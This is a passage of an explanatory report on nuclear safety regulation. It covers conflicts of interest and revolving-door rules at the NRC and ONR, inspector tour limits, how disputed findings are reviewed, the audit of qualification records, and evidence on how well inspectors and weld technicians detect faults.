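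The inspector general referred the case to the Department of Justice, but federal prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges, so no court decided whether Merrifield had broken the law. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) still used the word "violated" in its headline. In its *Letter to President Obama Regarding IG Investigation of Jeffrey Merrifield* (2009), the group told the president about the file and asked the White House to seek civil penalties.

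Both votes may have been right, but the case is still troubling because Merrifield decided for himself when he had a conflict and left little for anyone else to check. If the agency's lawyers had held a written list of companies, they could have stopped a vote before he cast it. The 2012 rule on notifying the ethics office partly addresses this, but it applies only once negotiation starts, and Merrifield had been approaching companies for some time before he had an offer to negotiate.

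### Seeing the plant as the company sees it

Resident inspectors work at one plant for years and live nearby. They depend on its staff for information every day, and their children may go to the same schools as the staff's children. An inspector who has watched the maintenance manager fix 50 small problems may accept the manager's word on the next one without checking.

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a manual chapter that took effect in March 2025, defines objectivity as being "free from both partiality and antagonism" towards a licensee. Antagonism is a problem too, because an inspector who has fallen out with a plant's managers may pursue trivial faults and overlook serious ones.

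The agency's main protection has been to limit how long a resident can stay, but it has relaxed the limit.

| Date | Rule on a resident inspector's time at one site |
|---|---|
| From 1997 | No more than 7 years |
| 2024 | Still 7 years, but a second policy allows repeat tours at the same plant, even without a break |
| September 2025 | The Commission approves a limit of 10 years |
| July 2026 | 10 years, with a return allowed after at least 4 years in other posts |

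A complaint exposed a contradiction between the two 2024 policies. After a tour at one plant, an inspector had worked at the NRC for several years on matters involving the same licensee. The agency then posted the inspector to a neighbouring plant run by that licensee. The complainant argued that nobody could stay objective after dealing with one company for so long.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the posting did not break the agency's policy, because managers had considered the factors listed in the new guidance. But it found the guidance inconsistent, because the agency had loosened one chapter of the manual and left the strict limit in another. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for the following six months added that inconsistent guidance can undermine confidence in the regulator's integrity and contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest.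 The NRC resolved the contradiction by removing the strict limit.

The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) contains the current rule. Promotion from resident to senior resident does not restart the ten years. The head of the reactor office must approve extensions, except short ones that let an inspector move in summer instead of winter. A regional administrator who wants to send an inspector back to a plant where they used to work has to consider whether other candidates are available, how many of the plant's senior managers have changed, and whether the inspector can be objective, and should record the reasons. A posting to a neighbouring plant counts as a new assignment if a different licensee runs that plant.

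Even so, an inspector could spend ten years at a plant, four elsewhere and then ten more at the same plant, a total of 20 years out of 24. Few people will do this, but the old limit would have prevented it.

### Why the NRC extended the tours

The NRC changed the limit because it had trouble filling the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) argued that requiring inspectors to move at least every seven years made them harder to recruit and keep. An inspector with a working spouse and a child halfway through school may well resign rather than move.

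A longer tour also means fewer vacancies. If every inspector stayed for the full term, a hypothetical agency with 120 resident posts would have to fill about 17 a year under a seven-year limit and 12 under a ten-year limit. The real difference is smaller because many inspectors leave before they reach either limit.

NRC staff told the commissioners that the agency had enough safeguards to detect a loss of objectivity during longer tours. Resident inspectors must spend at least a week each year inspecting at another site. Managers should watch each inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable, and must record the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. They look at whether the inspector checks the licensee's information independently and interprets the facts without bias when developing issues.

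These are useful checks, but a manager who visits for a day or two will struggle to notice what an inspector has stopped questioning. Senior managers also ask licensees what they think of the NRC's work at the site. A plant manager may complain about an inspector who is rude or unreasonable, but has little reason to complain about one who is too trusting.

Other pressures can also keep inspectors from spending the week at another site. In its self-assessment for 2025, the NRC gave itself a red rating, the worst, for a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". It blamed the government shutdown late that year and expected the measure to recover in 2026. This is plausible because the shutdown affected other inspection measures too. Seven resident offices were also less than 90 percent staffed during the year, which makes it harder to spare anyone for a week,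 although staffing had improved.

*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the Commission ordered a later assessment of how the longer tours and its other changes affect recruitment and retention, but not of how they affect objectivity. The Commission has separately asked for yearly figures on vacancies, applicants and inspectors serving beyond their limit. These would show how often the agency makes exceptions, but not whether long-serving inspectors miss more problems.

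The NRC could test this with records it already has. It could count how many problems each new resident inspector finds in the first six months that had existed for at least a year. If the number is higher after ten-year tours than after five-year ones, longer tours probably make inspectors less effective. The agency would have to allow for differences between plants, and it could conclude little about a previous inspector from a single newcomer's findings.

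### When former officials use their contacts

Section 207 of Title 18 limits what American officials may do after they leave. It has three main time limits:

- Former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a licence application, in which they took a substantial personal part.
- For two years, they may not do so on specific matters that were under their official responsibility during their last year.
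- For one year, senior officials may not contact their former agency to influence it on any matter on behalf of someone else.

The law restricts how former staff can represent a company but doesn't ban them from working for it. Suppose Ruth inspects a plant's cooling pumps, writes up a finding, and then joins the licensee. She can never argue against that finding before the NRC on the company's behalf. But she can generally help the company's engineers prepare their argument, as long as she stays in the background and doesn't disclose confidential information. The first two limits don't normally cover general rules, because these do not involve specific parties. A former official who helped write a regulation can therefore advise companies on how to meet it, and may later be able to lobby the agency to change it.

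After Merrifield left the NRC, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) argued that the existing rules could not prevent such cases. Its letter to Klein, quoted in POGO's *Former NRC Commissioner Moves Through Revolving Door*, called the case a reason to strengthen the rules. POGO later asked the NRC to bar Merrifield from contact with the agency for as long as the law allowed.

In Britain, the government's Business Appointment Rules require many civil servants to get approval for jobs they take within two years of leaving. The government can impose conditions, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. But ONR is a public corporation and its inspectors are not civil servants, so the restrictions on an ordinary inspector who resigns depend mainly on ONR's own terms of employment.

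Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised former ministers and the most senior civil servants on their new jobs. It could publish its advice and criticise people who ignored it, but could not punish them. The government then closed the committee and gave the cases of former ministers to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and those of senior officials to the Civil Service Commission. These checks matter to nuclear regulation mainly when a former energy minister or a senior official who dealt with nuclear policy wants to join a reactor company.

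A company can also influence a regulator without hiring anyone. In August 2019, senior NRC managers met privately with people from the nuclear industry while the agency was testing high energy arc faults, violent electrical faults that can start fires. The industry representatives thought the test procedures were inadequate and asked the NRC to stop the tests. An NRC manager agreed and stopped them the same day.

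The NRC had spent about $437,000 on experiments it could no longer use. It later repeated them under essentially the same procedures, spending about $377,000 on the repeated work. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that undocumented contacts with the industry had influenced the decision. NRC policy allows private meetings for general exchanges of information, but the managers had discussed technical details of work in progress. If they had announced the meeting and published a summary, other experts could have challenged the criticism of the tests before the agency acted. The NRC has since written a new procedure for such meetings.

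Inspectors could also steer work towards their friends, so the NRC forbids its inspectors to recommend a consultant to a licensee that asks for help. After consulting a manager, an inspector may refer the licensee to a trade directory, a professional society or another licensee that has solved a similar problem. If there is immediate danger and no time for this, the inspector may name consultants with a manager's approval.

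### Do officials really go easy on future employers?

The Merrifield case shows what can happen, but not how often. Studies comparing the decisions of many officials in other fields have found conflicting effects from the prospect of a future job.

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied examiners at the US patent office, some of whom later joined firms whose applications they had handled. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The patents were also of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them, so the examiners were probably not just joining firms with better inventions.

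A study of financial enforcement suggests the opposite. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tracked 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. The evidence was mostly consistent with the idea that lawyers who hope for a job in private practice work harder on their cases to show their skill. Law firms that defend companies against the commission want people who know how to win such cases.

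*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more staff left American bank regulators for the private sector when enforcement was more intense. This also counts against the idea that banks mainly reward leniency. Banks may need former regulators most when the rules are strict and complicated. But this could give officials an incentive to make rules more complicated than necessary.

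An official's incentive therefore depends on what the future employer can see and what it values. A patent examiner's leniency benefits the applicant directly, while a lawyer's skill in court is visible to every firm in the field. Nuclear inspectors resemble both, because a licensee might want to hire the inspector who found a fault that its own engineers had missed, or might prefer the one who never caused a costly shutdown. Leniency is also harder to detect in an inspector, because nobody records the equipment an inspector chose not to check.

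*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large companies. Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of the auditors had been to the factory before. These were private auditors on short visits, so the result may not apply to a public inspector who spends years learning how a plant works. But it supports sending someone new from time to time.

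*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so their clients had apparently been paying partly for access to the senator. Lobbying a politician is different from talking to an engineer about a safety case, but the result is a good reason to restrict former officials' contact with their old agency.

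### The cost of strict bans

A regulator could forbid its staff to work for any licensee for several years after leaving. Staff would then have less reason to favor a company in the hope of a job there, but specialists would be more hesitant to join the regulator.

As an invented example, suppose an assessor expects to spend five years at a regulator and then take an industry job at £130,000 a year. A two-year ban would force her to work in another field for £90,000 a year, so she would lose £80,000 in total. To keep its offer as attractive as before, the regulator would have to pay her about £16,000 more in each of the five years, and it may already pay less than industry. A fault studies specialist whose skills are of little use outside nuclear power would lose more than a general engineer, so the ban would most discourage the people who are hardest to find.

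A broad ban could also leave fewer people in industry who understand what the regulator expects. A former assessor who helps a licensee write better safety cases saves the regulator's assessors time.

Narrower rules have fewer drawbacks. A regulator can bar a former inspector from handling matters she worked on but still let her take a job at another plant. For the few people who decide on licences worth billions, it could require a longer break before they join the industry, with part of their salary paid during that time. Japan's no-return rule is also narrow in one sense, because it covers government posts, while other rules cover jobs in the industry.

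Long contact with a plant calls for different measures, because inspectors may have no plan to leave and may not notice a change in their own judgement. Colleagues who are new to the plant can help without forcing an inspector's family to move. For instance, a regulator that extends tours to ten years could have an inspector from another region repeat a few of each resident's inspections every year without first seeing the resident's conclusions.

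## Who checks the work of qualified inspectors and assessors?

A fully qualified NRC inspector can examine a plant alone but can't decide by herself that a problem is serious. Her branch chief, risk analysts, a panel of managers and the licensee can all challenge the finding before it becomes final.

### A disputed finding

Suppose Ruth, now fully qualified, learns that a standby pump failed a routine test because a bearing had run dry. (The case and its figures are invented.) She reads the maintenance records and notes that the licensee's procedure left out the step for oiling the bearing. Mechanics last worked on the pump 60 days before the test.

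Ruth takes this to her branch chief, who should discuss it with her before she presents it to the licensee. His support matters because, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, an inspector may investigate an apparent violation if management agrees and resources allow.

Ruth then screens the problem with the questions in the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026). There are three possible results: the problem is too minor to count as a finding, it is green, or it needs further evaluation. If she thinks the questions lead to the wrong result, a review board must consider her view, and the head of reactor oversight at headquarters must approve any departure from the normal result.

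The pump needs further evaluation, so a risk analyst estimates how much its failure raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. Suppose losing the pump for a whole year would add 30 in a million to that chance. For 60 days, the increase is 30 × 60/365, or about 4.9 in a million. A finding is white above 1 in a million, yellow above 10 in a million and red above 100 in a million, so this one is white.

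The licensee's engineers argue that the bearing held enough oil for the first 50 days. If they are right, the pump was out of action for only ten days, the increase was 0.8 in a million, and the finding is green. The colour changes at about 12 days out of action, so the finding depends on when the bearing ran dry, and nobody saw that happen.

A second analyst has at least five working days to review the risk evaluation. The reviewer considers whether the main assumptions are reasonable and whether others would be equally valid, so the review is a good chance to question the 60-day assumption.

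The finding then goes to a panel with four voting members, as the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026) requires. One is a manager from Ruth's region, who presents the case. The others are headquarters managers responsible for the inspection programme, the technical subject and enforcement. They must reach a decision that all four can at least generally accept. If they can't, each writes a page on the disagreement and they meet again, usually within two weeks. If they still can't agree, more senior managers decide. For a simple white finding, the members can skip the meeting and agree by email.

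Suppose the panel supports a white finding. The NRC tells the licensee, which can reply in writing or ask for a meeting called a regulatory conference. At the conference, the licensee presents a laboratory test in which a similar bearing ran for 45 days without fresh oil. This reduces the period to 15 days and the increase in risk to 1.2 in a million, so the finding stays white.

The licensee now has 30 days to appeal, but it can argue only that the NRC departed from its own guidance, ignored facts about the plant that the licensee had already supplied, or lacked information that has only just become available. A licensee that neither replied in writing nor asked for a conference loses the right to appeal. The NRC aims to reach a final decision within 255 days of identifying a problem.

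These steps protect the licensee from a finding that is too severe better than they protect the public from one that is too mild. If the region lowers the finding to green after the conference, it normally doesn't have to go back to the panel. Only the licensee can appeal against a green finding, and it has no reason to. If the branch chief had talked Ruth out of pursuing the dry bearing on the first day, there would have been even less to review.

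### What supervisors can see

Chapter 0102 of the Inspection Manual sets the rules on inspectors' objectivity and on how managers supervise them. Ruth's branch chief should discuss her plans before an inspection and debrief her when she leaves the site. If she were a resident inspector, he would talk to her several times a week. He should also attend at least one of his inspectors' exit meetings each year.

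When the manager visits a plant, he tours it himself, looks in on the control room and compares what he sees with what his inspectors have told him. This is one of the few checks that can reveal a problem an inspector missed, because he might notice a leak that is not in any report. But he only has to visit one of his plants each quarter, in addition to observing each inspector once a year.

Managers ask licensees for their views, and the more senior of these managers should visit every site at least once every two years. The NRC's *Change Notice 25-004* (2025) traces the collection of this feedback to a 1991 instruction.

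Chapter 0102 also requires managers to make sure that inspectors do not track or chart minor issues. This stops inspectors from building a case against a licensee out of trivial faults, and the licensee is supposed to look for patterns in its own problems. But if Ruth found five badly oiled bearings in a year, each a minor issue, neither she nor her supervisor would have a chart showing that the licensee might have a wider maintenance problem.

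### When staff disagree with their managers

An NRC inspector whose branch chief overrules her can take the disagreement further. Staff can raise a concern with any manager under an open-door policy. An employee whose sign-off is required on a document can refuse to give it and explain why in writing, which the NRC calls non-concurrence. Staff who disagree with an established agency position can submit a differing professional opinion. A small panel that was not involved in the original decision studies the opinion, a senior manager rules on it, and the employee can appeal.

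Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, submitted such an opinion in 2013. He argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. The panel disagreed with him, and the NRC's executive director rejected his appeal in 2014. Peck still got people outside his chain of command to examine his argument and answer it in writing, though their answers don't settle who was right about the faults.

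These procedures only work if employees are willing to use them, and an inspector may hesitate to challenge the person who writes her appraisal. Someone must also have noticed a problem.

### An allegation of suppressed violations

In 2025, the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported on a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed apparent violations that inspectors had found at nuclear plants. The complaint, if true, would have been serious because a suppressed violation never reaches the significance panel.

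The investigators did not substantiate the complaint of misconduct against the supervisor. They found that the supervisor and at least one inspector sometimes disagreed, but that in some cases the supervisor later accepted the inspector's position or acted on it. They wrote to the supervisor with this conclusion and sent a copy to the supervisor's manager.

The licensee had received one of the allegedly suppressed violations as an "observation", an issue for the licensee to resolve, but had not resolved it when the investigation ended. The investigators saw no safety concern in it, and NRC staff planned to follow it up at a later inspection.

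The inquiry cleared the supervisor of the allegation, but it shows how much inspection findings depend on a supervisor's judgement. A supervisor can turn a possible violation into an observation for good technical reasons or to avoid a dispute with the licensee, and the inspection report may look the same either way.

### Outside experts and the inspector general

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the NRC's commissioners advice from outside their own staff. Congress made it a permanent body in 1957. It has up to 15 members, mostly part-time experts from universities, laboratories and industry. They review applications for new reactors and other major safety questions, and hold most of their meetings in public. The commissioners do not have to follow the committee's advice.

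The committee can find gaps in a review because its members study both the reactor and the staff's report on it. In 2020, three years into the NRC staff's review of NuScale's small reactor, they questioned whether water containing too little boron, which absorbs neutrons, could flow into the core after an accident and restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design. But the committee does not routinely review findings like Ruth's, and the presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to reduce the committee's work to the minimum the law requires.

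The inspector general can examine almost anything the agency does, often after a complaint, but cannot overturn a licensing decision. A recent investigation looked at the work of technical reviewers who had approved a change in how often certain plants must test the valves that keep high-pressure reactor water out of pipes built for much lower pressure. The change appeared to let plants wait six years between tests instead of two. It also removed the requirement for leak tests after the valves had operated and after a cold shutdown.

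The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated an allegation that the agency had abandoned its goal of keeping the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. It did not substantiate the allegation and identified no immediate safety issue. But it found that the reviewers had not questioned the lack of risk information in the application, and had not explained clearly enough in their report why the agency was departing from a technical position it had held for decades. The investigators could see both weaknesses in the documents. If a reviewer had instead asked for the risk figures and misread them, the investigators would have had a harder time discovering it.

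Poor records make such checks harder. In another case, the inspector general found that inspection reports varied in how fully they listed the documents inspectors had examined, because the NRC had not clearly defined which documents they should list. The NRC trained inspectors in all four regions in June 2025 and planned to write a definition.

### The 2025 audit of qualification programmes

The inspector general also checks whether the people doing the work are qualified. In 2023, an inquiry found that resident inspectors in the south-eastern region were examining spent fuel storage without the proper qualification. Its report and two others led to a wider audit, which covered headquarters and the regional offices and ran from June 2024 to April 2025.

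In an audit of qualification records, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General found that nobody could produce a record for seven of 148 people. Only 85 records were in the agency's two main systems, and division directors had to supply another 15. The auditors chose groups of staff that seemed to carry more risk, so the results don't give a reliable error rate for the whole agency. They also checked only records, not the quality of inspections or reviews.

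Different NRC offices kept their records in databases, spreadsheets or paper files, and some had resisted a central system. The agency had also cut many training coordinators under a downsizing programme that began in 2015, and their work passed mainly to first-line supervisors, who change posts often. When a region borrowed an inspector from headquarters, its managers confirmed the inspector's qualification by email, phone or word of mouth.

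Refresher training was no better organised. The auditors surveyed 1,973 employees, and 519 replied. When asked how they knew that a refresher was due, 67 percent said they kept track themselves, 25 percent said they got no reminder and only 11 percent said they received automatic emails. (People could choose more than one answer.) By contrast, many of the companies the NRC inspects use software that marks approaching deadlines in yellow and red and emails the employee.

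The auditors made three recommendations:

- Set up policies and a central system for managing and monitoring qualification records.
- Add guidance on refresher reminders to the documents that govern each qualification programme.
- Introduce a central, automated system to make sure that staff complete their refresher training.

In its reply of 14 January 2026, the agency said it had published a common framework for qualification programmes in August 2025. According to NRC OIG, the agency planned to have the tracking system working by 31 March and to revise the programme documents within the following six months. The inspector general accepted these plans but will close the recommendations only after confirming that the NRC has carried them out. The NRC manual's contents list of 28 August 2026 still listed the old editions of all four chapters due for revision, including one from 2011.

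### How ONR checks its own decisions

At ONR, a colleague reviews each assessment report before a senior inspector authorises it. If Helen, the fault studies specialist, accepts the cooling pumps because of tests in cold water, her reviewer should ask why those tests represent an accident in which the water is hot. The reviewer can judge this from the report alone. But if Helen forgot that the inlet might block, her report will not mention inlets. The reviewer is more likely to notice the gap if they list the possible faults before opening the report, as ONR advises Helen to do before she reads a safety case.

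At the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), directors of regulation take most decisions about particular licensees and answer for them to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, who is also ONR's chief executive. According to ONR's job description *Deputy Chief Nuclear Inspector*, the deputy oversees these decisions and makes sure that ONR has adequate procedures for review and appeal. The deputy also runs the process for issuing warrants and tries to settle disagreements between directors before they reach the Chief Nuclear Inspector.

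The same deputy manages the directors and has to deliver ONR's regulatory plans within budget. This gives the deputy a good knowledge of the work but also some reason to prefer favourable reports about it. ONR also has an internal audit and assurance framework, and the deputy must act on its findings. Licensees can challenge an enforcement notice outside ONR by appealing to an employment tribunal.

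### Problems that nobody wrote down

Most of these checks begin with a document.

| Check | What the checker examines | What it can catch | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch chief | Inspector's account, reports and occasional site visits | Weak evidence, bias, poor conduct | Faults that the inspector walked past |
| Risk analysts and significance panel | A written finding and risk evaluation | Wrong assumptions, inconsistent grading | Issues dropped before they reach the panel |
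| Licensee's response and appeal | The NRC's case against it | Errors that make a finding too severe | Errors that make it too mild |
| Staff dissent | A disputed decision | Problems that managers played down | Problems that no employee recognised |
| Advisory committee | Reactor designs and staff reviews | Gaps in major safety reviews | Faults at a particular plant |
| Inspector general | Complaints, records and interviews | Misconduct, missing records, unexplained decisions | Poor technical judgement in a tidy file |
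| ONR peer reviewer | An assessment report | Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support | Faults that the assessor never considered |

Adding reviewers who read an inspector's notes does little to catch the faults she didn't notice. Suppose a plant has 100 faults that a perfect inspector would find. A real inspector notices 70 but wrongly dismisses ten of them in her notes. If three reviewers read the notes and each catches half of the mistakes that remain, they correct about nine of the ten. A fourth reviewer would on average correct less than one more. But a second inspector who went to the plant and found half of the 30 faults that the first one missed would add 15.

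A second visit costs more than rereading the file, and the NRC is cutting its inspection hours. But it could still send a second inspector to a small random sample of inspections. This would let the agency estimate how much its inspectors miss, which it can't learn from their reports.

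## Does formal qualification make inspection better?

The number of findings at a plant depends on how many faults it has and on the chance that an inspector notices each one. If a plant has 100 faults and its inspectors notice 30 percent of them, they report 30. If another has 60 faults and its inspectors notice 50 percent, they also report 30. The second plant is safer and has better inspectors, but nobody could tell this from the reports.

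So if a regulator improves its training and findings rise, the inspectors may have improved or the plants may have become worse. Inspectors also decide whether a problem is serious enough to write up. If they write up four in five of the problems they notice, the first plant's count drops to 24 although nothing at the plant has changed.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, once tried to estimate how many faults American inspectors leave undiscovered. Inspectors issued 846 green findings in 2011. The group assumed that they examined about 5 percent of the work at each plant, and calculated that a complete examination might have produced another 16,074 findings. This assumes that the other 95 percent is just as faulty, but inspectors look where they expect trouble, so the estimate is probably too high in that respect. On the other hand, it leaves out the faults that inspectors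 missed in the work they did examine.

A better method is to have two inspectors examine the same area without seeing each other's results. Suppose the first finds 30 faults, the second finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. The first inspector found 15 of the second one's 25, so she probably notices about 60 percent of faults, and the area has about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. But if some faults are hard for anyone to see, both inspectors will miss them, and the calculation will make them look better than they are.

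To find out whether qualification helps, a regulator would need to measure how well the same people detect problems before and after they qualify, or compare similar people with and without the training. The closest studies instead compare inspectors with one another, compare findings between regions, or test how well technicians find cracks, and none compares nuclear inspectors before and after qualification.

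### Differences between inspectors and between regions

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to model how often violations occurred, allowing for violations that inspectors missed and for those that persisted from one inspection to the next. This let him study how detection rates varied among inspectors and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events at the plants.

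Because violations can persist, a later inspection can reveal what an earlier one missed. If an inspector finds a valve that has been in the wrong position for a year, the colleague who inspected the same system six months ago must have overlooked it. One such case could be bad luck, but researchers can use a model to look for a pattern over hundreds of inspections. The results still depend on assumptions about how violations arise and how managers assign inspectors. For example, if the best inspectors go to the worst plants, researchers have to separate the effect of the inspectors' skill from that of the plants' condition.

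Feinstein's data predate the present oversight process, and he compared inspectors with each other, not the same inspector at different stages of training. But the NRC could use his method on its current records. If it added the date each inspector qualified and the route they took, it could estimate whether detection improves after qualification.

In 2013, GAO published a simpler comparison of the NRC's four regions, covering findings and violations from 2000 to 2012. In the table below, "low-level" means green findings and the least serious category of violation.

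| | Northeast | Southeast | Midwest | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Low-level findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Inspection hours per reactor | 21,600 | 16,100 | 21,100 | 18,900 |
| Low-level findings per 1,000 hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| More serious findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

A reactor in the West had about 2.7 times as many low-level findings as one in the Southeast. NRC officials suggested that some regions inspected for longer, but western inspectors spent only 17 percent more hours per reactor than south-eastern ones. For each hour of inspection, they reported 2.3 times as many findings. (GAO gives a ratio of more than 3.5, because it divided the findings per hour by the number of reactors, although the hours already reflect how many reactors a region has.)

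The officials' other explanations were only slightly more convincing. They thought older reactors had more findings, but the West had the youngest reactors. Extra oversight also explained little, because reactors in the two regions had spent similar amounts of time under it. Ownership may explain part of the difference, since companies that run several plants can share lessons between them. In the Southeast, 94 percent of reactors belonged to such companies, compared with 24 percent in the West. But the Midwest had a higher share than the Northeast and still had more findings.

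Much of the gap in low-level findings between plants in the West and the Southeast probably came from the inspectors and their managers. Western plants had only slightly more serious findings per reactor, and one would expect a larger difference if they were in much worse condition. Serious findings also go through much more review, which leaves less room for regional habits. Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the West, told GAO that their region pursued minor findings more aggressively and that some branch chiefs read the criteria differently. A region could also combine several problems into one finding or report each one separately.

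The NRC's qualification programme covered all four regions, so a shared programme was not enough to make inspectors consistent. CBS News reported that Paul Blanch, an engineer and former industry whistleblower, called the oversight process "totally arbitrary" and said the agency did not train its inspectors consistently.

### What happened when the NRC retrained its inspectors

After GAO recommended a proper analysis, the NRC gave staff from headquarters and all four regions the same written cases. According to GAO, the staff had to identify what the licensee had done wrong and judge how much it mattered. Since everyone had the same facts, differences in the answers had to come from the staff or the guidance.

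The NRC's *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015) reported that the regions applied some guidance differently, that the guidance needed to be clearer, and that regions had not shared the results of training as widely as they could have. The agency's annual self-assessments had covered only significant issues, so the inconsistency had lasted longer than it might have.

The study found no connection between inspectors' experience and the regional differences. Experience may still matter, but it doesn't explain why the regions differed. The exercise also began with problems that someone had already found, as do the written scenarios in the NRC's training.

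In 2015, the NRC gave inspectors new guidance and training on which problems are too minor to report. King writes that the regions then became noticeably more consistent and reported fewer green findings. This is perhaps the clearest sign that training can change what American inspectors report. But the agency also changed other rules in the following years, including its examples of minor issues, so training was only one cause of the fall. King says the threshold is still open to subjective interpretation. The NRC gave the training only once, and he says its effect fades as inspectors leave.

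The NRC's records can be used to roughly separate changes in the plants from changes in the inspectors. Some findings are "self-revealing", meaning that the problem affected equipment or operations and so came to light without an inspector. These fell by between 25 and 50 percent over about 20 years. Findings that inspectors identified fell much more sharply between 2015 and 2020, then rose by more than the self-revealing ones between 2021 and 2024. They were lowest in 2020 because the pandemic limited what inspectors could do. Both types of finding should fall if plants improve, so the larger swings in inspector-identified findings probably have more to do with how inspectors worked and what they chose to record.

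None of this shows whether the 2015 training made inspectors better at finding faults. An inspector who stops reporting trivial problems may have more time to look for serious ones, or may get into the habit of ignoring problems.

### What inspectors overlooked at Davis-Besse

Leaking boric acid corroded the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant over several years while the NRC had resident inspectors there. Deposits from the leak clogged the filters of radiation monitors and fouled the plant's air coolers well before workers found the hole in the lid in 2002. An inspector could have known about the clogged filters without connecting them to the lid.

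The refresher training the NRC introduced afterwards was reasonable if inspectors did not know what the deposits could mean. But one failure isn't enough to judge the inspectors' training. One would also need to know how many similar leaks inspectors had caught early, and such cases attract little attention.

The years since are also hard to interpret, because in 2003 the NRC ordered plants with this type of reactor to examine their lids more thoroughly. If plants now find corrosion sooner, the reason may be those examinations rather than the training.

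### Blind tests for people who look for cracks

The best data on detection come from technicians who examine metal for cracks. They work for licensees or contractors, not for the regulator. In ultrasonic testing, a technician moves a probe over a weld to send sound waves through the metal, and a crack reflects some of the sound back.

In the PISC trials, which began in the 1970s, teams from several countries examined the same flawed steel blocks. Researchers then cut the blocks open to see what the teams had missed. Plants can't cut open a weld that is still in use, so the industry tests technicians on sample welds instead.

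*Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*, by Cumblidge and D'Agostino of the NRC, analyses the American version of these tests. The technicians don't know where the cracks are, and they fail if they miss too many or report too many that don't exist. One test uses welds that cracked in service in the 1980s and were cut out of reactors.

In one common test format, a technician must find at least eight of ten cracks to pass. If she finds each crack with probability *p*, her chance of passing, ignoring false alarms, is 45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰. Someone who finds half of all cracks has about a 5 percent chance of passing, someone who finds 74 percent has an even chance, and someone who finds 90 percent has a 93 percent chance. Candidates can try up to three times a year, so someone who finds half of all cracks has about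 a 16 percent chance of passing within a year.

The table gives results from 2011 to 2014 for technicians using manual methods.

| Test | People tested | Passed first time | Passed within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stainless steel welds with cracks from service | 65 | 63% | 82% |
| Requalification on the same kind of weld | 110 | 57% | 83% |
| Ferritic steel welds (all five cracks required) | 125 | 50% | 81% |
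| Welds between different metals | 16 | 81% | 100% |

From these pass rates, Cumblidge and D'Agostino estimated that technicians who qualify find roughly 75 to 85 percent of cracks in the laboratory. They consider this estimate cautious, partly because some candidates may have failed for reporting cracks that weren't there rather than for missing real ones.

They also estimated how much the test improves the workforce by keeping weak candidates out, using mixtures of skill that would produce the pass rates for the first test in the table. If most candidates were fairly similar, those who passed would be only about 1.5 percentage points better at finding cracks than all candidates. If a fifth of the candidates were unskilled, the gain would be 4.8 points, the largest consistent with those pass rates.

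Technicians must retake this test every three years, and the results help to decide between these two possibilities. If the first test had removed a large unskilled group, about 77 percent of those who passed it should pass again at the first attempt. If candidates were similar to begin with, about 66 percent should. Of the 110 people who retook the test, 57 percent passed at the first attempt. With so few people, chance could move the result by about nine points either way, so it is just consistent with 66 percent but not with 77 percent.

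The test therefore seems to do little good by removing weak candidates. It may still do a lot by making people prepare, but pass rates can't show this because nobody measured the technicians before they prepared. Cumblidge and D'Agostino also conclude that technicians at best maintain their skill between tests. This may be because a technician who misses a crack in a real weld usually gets no correction.

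The laboratory results may also overstate how well technicians perform at a plant, where they may be working in heat and protective clothing with little time. Cumblidge and D'Agostino note that there had recently been notable failures in the field, often partly because of human error, and that the NRC had begun research into the differences between laboratory and field performance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* describes a weld that workers examined in 2008 with a probe that could miss a crack if the signal bounced off at an angle. In 2013, workers used a probe with a wider view. The NRC issued a green finding for the earlier, ineffective method. Cumblidge's main conclusion about the case was that no procedure works if people "rationalize away detected indications", that is, if they find reasons to dismiss signals they have seen.

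This evidence applies only partly to plant inspectors. A technician knows which weld to examine and what kind of flaw to look for, while an inspector has to choose where to look and may come across anything from a bad calculation to a loose bolt. An inspector's detection rate could therefore be much lower than 75 percent. But the tests show that a safety authority can demand direct evidence that people are able to find flaws. The NRC has long demanded it of the people who examine welds, but it does not test its own inspectors in this way.

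### Auditors and restaurant inspectors

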